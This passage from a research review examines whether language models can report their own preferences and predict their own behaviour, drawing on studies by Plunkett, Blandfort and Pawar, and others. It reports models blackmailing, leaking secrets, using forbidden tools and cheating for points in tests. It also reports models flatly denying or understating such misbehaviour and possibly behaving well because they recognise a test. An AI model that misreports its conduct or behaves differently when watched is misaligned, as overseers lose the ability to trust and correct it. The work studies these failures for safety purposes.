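| After training on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80.

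A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55 per cent. These figures are probably slightly too low, because the estimates of the weights come from only 50 choices per character and contain errors.

The further training also made the models better at reporting preferences that the researchers hadn't trained into them. The models used their existing beliefs to make choices for 100 new characters, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Common sense can't explain the results for random weights, but it could have contributed to these scores, since a model can use the same general beliefs to make a choice and to describe it.

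General similarity can't explain those results either. The original GPT-4o is a near-copy of the trained one, yet its reports had almost no relation to the new preferences. In an earlier experiment, models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. Song and colleagues point out that such results could come from associations in the original training data between a behaviour and descriptions of it. Random weights avoid this problem, because the original training data would contain no text linking Macbeth's choices of condo to his randomly assigned preferences.

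The experiment doesn't test for privileged access in Binder and colleagues' sense. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the same 5,000 choices but didn't compare either model's reports with the weights the other was using. Both had learned much the same weights, so each might have described the other's tastes as accurately as its own. The models could also have learned these tastes as facts about a character. An experiment that trained the assistant to choose this way under its own name would come closer to measuring its preferences.

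Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. Training on choices may also have taught the models to give matching reports without examining anything internal. *Can LLMs Introspect?* similarly notes that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge. Even so, nobody had described these preferences to the models, and the reports were much more accurate than general knowledge would allow.

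### Whether a useful answer needs privileged access

A developer who wants to know whether a model will abandon correct answers needs accurate predictions, whichever model makes them. Llama's predictions about itself were right 74.5 per cent of the time, so the developer can use them even though GPT-4o's were slightly better.

If an outside model predicts a model's choices more accurately than the model itself does, the developer should ask the outside model instead. Blandfort and Pawar found that when models and an outside analyst had the same record of a model's past behaviour, the analyst's predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with later measurements, compared with 0.19 for the models' own predictions.

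Access to a model's internal activity doesn't guarantee better predictions either. In *Would this change your answer?*, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether a change to a prompt would alter the behaviour of two other models. Its predictions were no more accurate with any of three tools for reading those models' internal activity than with the conversation alone. The tools influenced its predictions, but made them worse about as often as they made them better.

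Privileged access would be more useful when there are few records of a model's choices. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of text. With 0.8 per cent of the training data, Llama reached between 71 and 89 per cent of its final scores, depending on the measure. Qwen3-8B, trained on the same Llama features, reached only 24 to 66 per cent of its own final scores, which were lower than Llama's. Describing features is a different task from predicting choices, but a similar reduction in the data needed for prediction would help a researcher who can collect only a few hundred test choices.

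An outside predictor without records of an unusual model can use only general knowledge of assistants. The model itself could do better if its answers depended on its unusual preferences, whether or not it was introspecting in Lindsey's sense. Plunkett and colleagues' results suggest this advantage could be large, since the trained models described their new preferences far more accurately than the original models did.

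## Predicting how often one will act, across situations

Plunkett and colleagues could check their models' reports because they had chosen the models' preferences themselves. Developers usually want to know about tendencies that nobody intended, such as how often a model gives in to a user who is wrong. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can predict such rates, and whether the predictions are specific to the model making them. The models did poorly on both: their predictions contained some information about which situations are riskier, but nearly all of it applied equally well to other models.

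### Nine tests of behaviour

The study used nine tests, most of them taken from public benchmarks. Each one measures how often a model does something in a range of situations:

| Test | Situations compared | What the researchers count |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Kinds of decision, such as loans or parole, and the applicant's demographic group | The gap in "yes" decisions compared with a 40-year-old white man |
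| Misuse under pressure | Tasks in a simulated workplace | Use of a forbidden tool when a safe one works as well |
| Exam accuracy | School and university subjects | Correct answers |
| Caving to pushback | The same subjects | Correct answers that the model drops when the user disagrees |
| Cheating for points | The same subjects | Picks of an option that the model believes is wrong but that earns the most points |
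| Airline rules | Customers' requests that the airline's policy forbids | Forbidden changes to bookings |
| Handing over | The same requests | Transfers to a human agent |
| Lying under pressure | Topics and kinds of pressure | Statements that contradict what the model says when nobody is pressing it |
| Agentic misalignment | 24 versions of three scenarios | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die |

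Blandfort and Pawar ran these tests on twelve model entries from six companies. Six were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, with reasoning off and on.

The study compared fifteen ways of predicting how often a model acts in different situations. Some relied on asking the model itself. Others relied on asking a different model, watching the model in invented scenarios, or using only the measured behaviour of other models. The study used one part of the data to choose the best settings, recorded thirteen claims about what the rest would show, and then scored the methods on the rest once. Nine claims held exactly, one held in part, and three failed.

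### One test from start to finish

To measure how often Llama-3.3-70B caves to pushback, the researchers ask it 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects. Whenever it gets one right, the user insists that another option is correct, and the researchers record whether Llama gives up its answer. If it got 15 chemistry questions right and then abandoned 6 of those answers, its rate for chemistry would be 40 per cent. The researchers use the rates from 34 subjects to choose settings and keep the other 23 for the final scoring.

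They then asked Llama for predictions. When they only described the situation and named the subject, Llama always answered 0 per cent. Its predictions therefore didn't rank the subjects and scored zero.

They also showed Llama each exact question, along with the user's objection, and asked it to predict the outcome. Averaging its answers within each subject gave a predicted rate, which correlated with the measured rate at 0.20. The cross-model mean correlated more strongly, at 0.37.

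This one example has only 23 subjects, too few to distinguish weak self-knowledge from none. The main results are averages over up to 93 combinations of model and test.

### What extra information adds

| What the predictor had | Who predicted, and about whom | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
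| | Other models, each about itself, averaged | 0.10 |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| | An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4), about the model | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| | Other models, each about itself, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Nobody; the prediction is their average | 0.53 |

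When a model was given only a description, its predictions about itself were almost useless. They improved when it was given its own record, and again when it was given the exact questions. Even then, the typical correlation was 27 per cent of its noise ceiling.

Unstable answers can't explain this, because the models gave much the same wrong answers every time. When Blandfort and Pawar split the repeated answers into two halves, the correlation between the halves was 0.8 to 0.95.

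The exact questions are a fairer test on some evaluations than on others. For an exam question, the model has the same information when it predicts as when it answers. For the airline and the other simulated workplaces, it has only the opening of an interaction that may run to dozens of steps, so a poor prediction may only mean that the model couldn't predict how the interaction would develop.

The 0.53 in the last row indicates how much models have in common and is not a target for self-prediction. The cross-model mean correlated with a model's behaviour at 0.89 for cheating and 0.83 for exam accuracy, but at −0.09 for airline rules. Self-knowledge could therefore have predicted behaviour much better than the cross-model mean did on the airline test, but models' predictions from the exact requests correlated with their behaviour at only 0.11.

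### Whether the answers are about the model

Questions about "you" didn't produce better predictions than the same questions about AI agents in general. With the exact test questions, the self-predictions scored 0.03 lower on average, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher. When Blandfort and Pawar also removed "you" from the description, the two versions scored within 0.01 of each other.

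Other models' answers did even better, at 0.35, but much of that lead probably comes from averaging them, which cancels out errors that differ between models.

A comparison without averaging is more informative. Blandfort and Pawar scored every model's predictions against every model's behaviour. Predictions correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of the others. The difference, called the self-advantage, is only 0.02, so swapping predictions between models would barely reduce their average accuracy.

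In the data used for choosing settings, the self-advantage was 0.21 for misuse and 0.17 for exam accuracy. One of the thirteen claims was that these two tests would stand out again. The claim failed, because in the final data the self-advantage was −0.11 for misuse and 0.03 for exam accuracy. The earlier advantage may have been due to chance.

Records of past behaviour gave the same result. Six models each read partial records of all six models' measured rates, one at a time, and predicted the missing rates. They did no better with their own record (0.24) than with another model's (0.25). They also showed no advantage in predicting themselves when given only the models' names. All five other models predicted Llama-3.3's exam accuracy better than Llama-3.3 did.

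After Blandfort and Pawar removed what the cross-model mean could predict, the partial correlation was 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20) for self-predictions from the exact questions and 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, for direct self-reports. The 0.12 came mainly from discrimination (0.15) and caving to pushback (0.21). It could reflect a little self-knowledge or just careful reading of the questions.

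Another check helps decide between these explanations. Suppose a model predicts that it would cave on 40 of 100 history questions, but that AI agents in general would cave on 30. If the difference reflects self-knowledge, the model should also cave more often than other models do on history questions. The researchers correlated the predicted differences with the actual ones in four versions of the experiment on the smaller models. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, and all four intervals included zero. The extra information therefore seems more likely to come from careful reading.

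### When reading a question means answering it

In one experiment, six models saw the exact exam questions and predicted how well a named model would do on them. Their predictions correlated with the results at 0.41 when the name was their own and at 0.21 for other names, which at first seemed to show self-knowledge.

However, when models predicted other models' results, their predictions fitted their own results (0.28) better than the other models' (0.21). Blandfort and Pawar think that reading a question triggers the processing the model would use to answer it, and that this influences the prediction. For example, if a chemistry question is hard for the predicting model, that model may predict that Gemini will get it wrong, even though the question would be easy for Gemini.

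The leak is information that an outside observer doesn't have, but the model applies it to whichever model the question names. Whether this counts as introspection depends on the definition. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes looking for computation that a model uses both to make a decision and to report on itself. The leak may involve such shared computation, but Blandfort and Pawar saw only the models' answers, not their internal activity.

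The leak doesn't fully explain the result, because predictions under a model's own name still fitted its results better than its predictions about others did (0.41 against 0.28). But this experiment used data with a large self-advantage on exam accuracy, which almost disappeared in the final data. On the misuse test, predictions under the model's own name scored 0.27, barely above the 0.25 that the leak alone would give.

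### Flattering answers

The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was on the level of the predictions. On the six tests where a high rate means misbehaviour, models predicted rates for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. With the exact questions, the gap was 9 points.

The table shows the average error of predictions made from a description, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean that the prediction was too low.

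| Test | About itself | About AI agents in general | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating for points | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 | −17 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Caving to pushback | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Misuse under pressure | −42 | −35 | −6 |
| Airline rules | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| Exam accuracy | −8 | −15 | +7 |

(Some differences are off by one because of rounding.)

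Models' predictions of their own exam accuracy rose by 7 points, so the shift is towards whatever makes the model look better, not towards lower numbers in general. Blandfort and Pawar did this analysis after seeing the final data, not to test a prediction made in advance, but the shift has the same direction on all six tests of misbehaviour.

They recommend asking about AI agents in general, with the exact questions in view, because they consider this the best-calibrated method. It does reduce the average bias across all nine tests, from −9 to −2 points, but individual errors are typically just as large. The mean absolute error was 23 points for questions about "you" and 24 for questions about agents in general. On cheating, the flattering answers from a description were almost right on average, while the answers about agents in general were far too high.

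The general and personal questions produce different rankings of the situations, so the general question isn't a corrected version of the personal one. In the smaller models, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.35, even with the exact test questions. Switching questions gives a researcher a different prediction of about the same accuracy.

### Flat denials

On the misuse test, every model predicted 0 per cent for every situation. Among the nine entries that ever used a forbidden tool, the actual rate averaged 42 per cent. Models also predicted rates close to zero for blackmail and the other forms of agentic misalignment, even when given the complete instructions and emails.

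The word "you" makes such answers more common. In an experiment with the six smaller models, 72 per cent of answers about "you" were exactly 0, compared with 49 per cent of answers about AI agents in general. Models often answered the question about "you" with a policy, such as not giving in to users, and the question about AI agents with an estimate of how a typical assistant would react.

When Blandfort and Pawar added an explanation of how each test works and what it counts, the predictions got slightly worse on average. On cheating, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction fell from 75 per cent to 0, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44 to 8. The explanation made the wrongdoing clearer by describing the behaviour as picking a wrong answer for points. Without it, the question may have seemed to be about trying to get a good score, which sounds harmless. The explanation improved predictions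 only for exam accuracy, which involves no wrongdoing.

The list experiment didn't get round the denials, although it used about half of all the calls made for predictions. The researchers also tried other ways to make admissions easier:

- Promising anonymity, or asking in the third person, left the denials as they were.
- A randomised-response question, which gives the respondent a deniable way out, produced a correlation of 0.47 on caving to pushback, but for only one model. The signal came from how often that model took the way out, and not from what it admitted.
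- Slang, together with a remark that models do this all the time, produced a correlation of about 0.47 on the misuse test, again for one model. For the others it produced denials or noise.

Pushing models to give more answers above zero generally made the correlations worse. A researcher could look for a method that works on a particular model, but would need that model's measured rates to know whether it worked.

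It was more useful to ask models in which of two situations they would be more likely to act. Their answers gave an average correlation of 0.22, the highest of any method that used only descriptions. The correlation was 0.21 on the misuse test, where direct questions had produced only zeros. A comparison doesn't require the model to admit to any particular rate, and it may also be an easier question.

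In the test of whether models cave to pushback, some models consistently rated themselves most resistant in the subjects where they gave in most. Reversing their ratings recovers some information, but here too the researcher must first measure how often each model gives in, to know which models' ratings to reverse.

### Watching the model in invented scenarios

A researcher can also put the model in similar situations and count how often it acts, instead of asking it to predict. Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 write 25 scenarios from each description, ran the model through each scenario twice, and had another model judge whether it took the action. This was their most expensive method, but its results had a correlation of only 0.14 with the model's behaviour in the real tests.

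The exception was agentic misalignment, where it reached 0.56 and beat every other method, including the cross-model mean (0.30). These scenarios are deliberately extreme, so models react more differently from one another, and observing a particular model is more informative.

Another of the thirteen claims, that giving the scenario writer the exact test material would help, failed. The overall correlation was 0.11, and the correlation for agentic misalignment fell to 0.27. The writer copied the form of the originals, such as an inbox full of emails, but seldom recreated the pressure that led models to misbehave. In the scenario where a person could die, models let the person die in up to 85 per cent of runs of the original, but almost never in the copies. When the writer had only a short description to work from, it went straight to the decision.

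A short description might make a model think of different situations from the ones in the test, and its predictions might be correct for those situations. The invented scenarios also allowed a check for this, because the predictions would then match the model's behaviour in the invented scenarios better than in the test. They did for discrimination (0.53 against 0.35). For cheating and airline rules, the predictions matched behaviour in the test better, and for caving to pushback they matched neither.

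Observation can predict behaviour much better when the situations are real. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that ChatGPT users had with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release, the misbehaviour rates in these replies correlated at 0.91 with the rates after release, on a logarithmic scale.

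That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.14. It covers many kinds of misbehaviour, some much rarer than others, and it is easier to tell rare kinds from common ones than to rank similar situations. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although they did better for behaviours whose rates changed a lot. The largest error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, for which the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated set-up and the real one, especially in the tools the model had.

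### Whether stronger models do better

On the four tests with enough variation to compare all the models, the frontier models' direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with an interval from 0.12 lower to 0.17 higher. Blandfort and Pawar had predicted that they could rule out an improvement of more than 0.05. Because the interval includes larger improvements, this was the third claim to fail. Frontier models may be somewhat better at describing themselves, but the study was too small to tell.

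With the exact questions, reasoning raised the score of DeepSeek V4 Pro's self-predictions by 0.19 and GPT-5.5's by 0.06, and lowered Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.03. For questions about AI agents in general, the changes were 0.28, 0.26 and −0.05, respectively. Reasoning seems to help models work out how an assistant would behave, and they benefit at least as much when the question isn't about them.

### Training a model on its own record

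Ordinary training doesn't reward models for predicting their own behaviour, so they may only need training on that task. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, each on its own measured behaviour. Each training example showed some yes-or-no questions of one kind and asked how many of 100 such questions the model would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the measured rate.

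The researchers scored each model on how well it predicted its own acquiescence gap, which measures a habit of saying "yes". If a model endorses taking risks in 70 per cent of questions where "yes" means endorsing it, but in 50 per cent of those where "no" does, its gap is 20 points. The researchers chose this measure because the gaps, unlike the raw rates, are almost unrelated from one model to another.

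Training changed the very behaviour that the models were learning to describe. Let b be the rate in the record and h(b) the model's actual rate after training on that record. If the model has learned to report b, its report is correct only when

h(b) = b.

A rate that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point. Suppose a model says "yes" 60 per cent of the time and learns to report 60, but the training lowers its actual rate to 45. The researchers could measure the trained model's rate, train the original model on the new record, and repeat. If h(b) were 30 + b/4, the rates would go from 60 to 45, 41 and then 40, where report and behaviour agree. Real training might not converge like this, and the study reports only one round.

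Before training, the predicted and actual gaps correlated at 0.46 for Llama, 0.76 for Gemma and Qwen, and −0.17 for DeepSeek. After training, the correlations were above 0.7 for all four models, both with the old record and with their new behaviour. Llama's gaps had changed most, by an average of 27 points, compared with 4 to 12 for the others. Its two correlations also differed most, at 0.93 and 0.74. The paper's table labels 0.93 as the correlation with Llama's new behaviour, but the text implies that it is the correlation with the old record.

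The scores before training are surprisingly high for models that supposedly know nothing specific about themselves. If the gaps are almost unrelated between models, general knowledge of AI assistants shouldn't produce a correlation of 0.76. The models saw example questions, so they may have worked out how they would answer them. Scoring each model's predictions against the other models' gaps, as in the main study, would show whether this is an exception to the general result.

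The training didn't carry over well to the main tests. Direct self-reports about discrimination improved in all four models, by 0.41 for Gemma. But training had also made most of the models behave more like the others, which makes any general prediction more accurate. After subtracting the improvement in the cross-model mean, Gemma's gain was 0.29 and the others' were between 0.07 and 0.14. Llama's and Qwen's rates on this test had also failed the study's reliability filter. Self-reports about exam accuracy and caving to pushback did not improve consistently.

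The researchers also trained models as Binder and colleagues had, to predict a property of their response to a single prompt. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent. On the main tests, the score for its direct self-reports hardly changed, from 0.18 to 0.19, and the score for its predictions from the exact questions rose from 0.45 to 0.50. Three other models showed the same pattern. A model can therefore become much better at predicting its next response without learning how often it does something across many situations.

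A model might avoid the fixed-point problem if it could foresee how training would change it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether fine-tuning on a given dataset would make them more prone to failures such as deception or flattery. The models' forecasts of their own changes were worse than chance. A system that combined another model's reading of the training data with results from training weaker models did much better. Given one case where the failure increased and one where it didn't, the system gave the first a higher probability about 80 per cent of the time.

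### What the tests leave out

The safest models are the hardest to study in this way. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never misbehaved in 20 runs of each of the 24 versions of the agentic misalignment test. Blandfort and Pawar had to leave out these cases, among others, so their averages cover only models that misbehave at least sometimes.

These models may also have recognised that they were being tested. If a model behaves well only because it notices the test, it could misbehave more often in ordinary use than the study measured, and the study could not detect this. This is less of a problem for the replayed conversations of Williams and colleagues, because models suspected a test in them about as rarely as in real use.

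The 93 combinations of model and test are not fully independent. Three models appear twice, once with reasoning off and once with it on. Three of the tests use the same exam questions, and two use the same airline conversations. The intervals treat all the combinations as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

For research on preferences, the tests' choice of behaviours matters most. Nearly all the tests measure misconduct or competence, and developers train models to deny that they would misbehave. Developers have much less reason to train a model to deny that it would rather write a ghost story than convert 200 temperatures, so flat denials should be less common when the questions are about ordinary preferences. The answers might still be no more specific to the model.

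Of the behaviors in the nine tests, handing a customer over to a human agent is the closest to an ordinary habit, and it is often sensible. Models still understated how often they did it, by 38 points when they had only a description. When they had the exact requests, their predictions about themselves scored 0.22, much better than their predictions about AI agents in general (0.02). But the average of other models' predictions about themselves scored almost as well (0.21), and none of these figures is precise because there were only seven situations per model.
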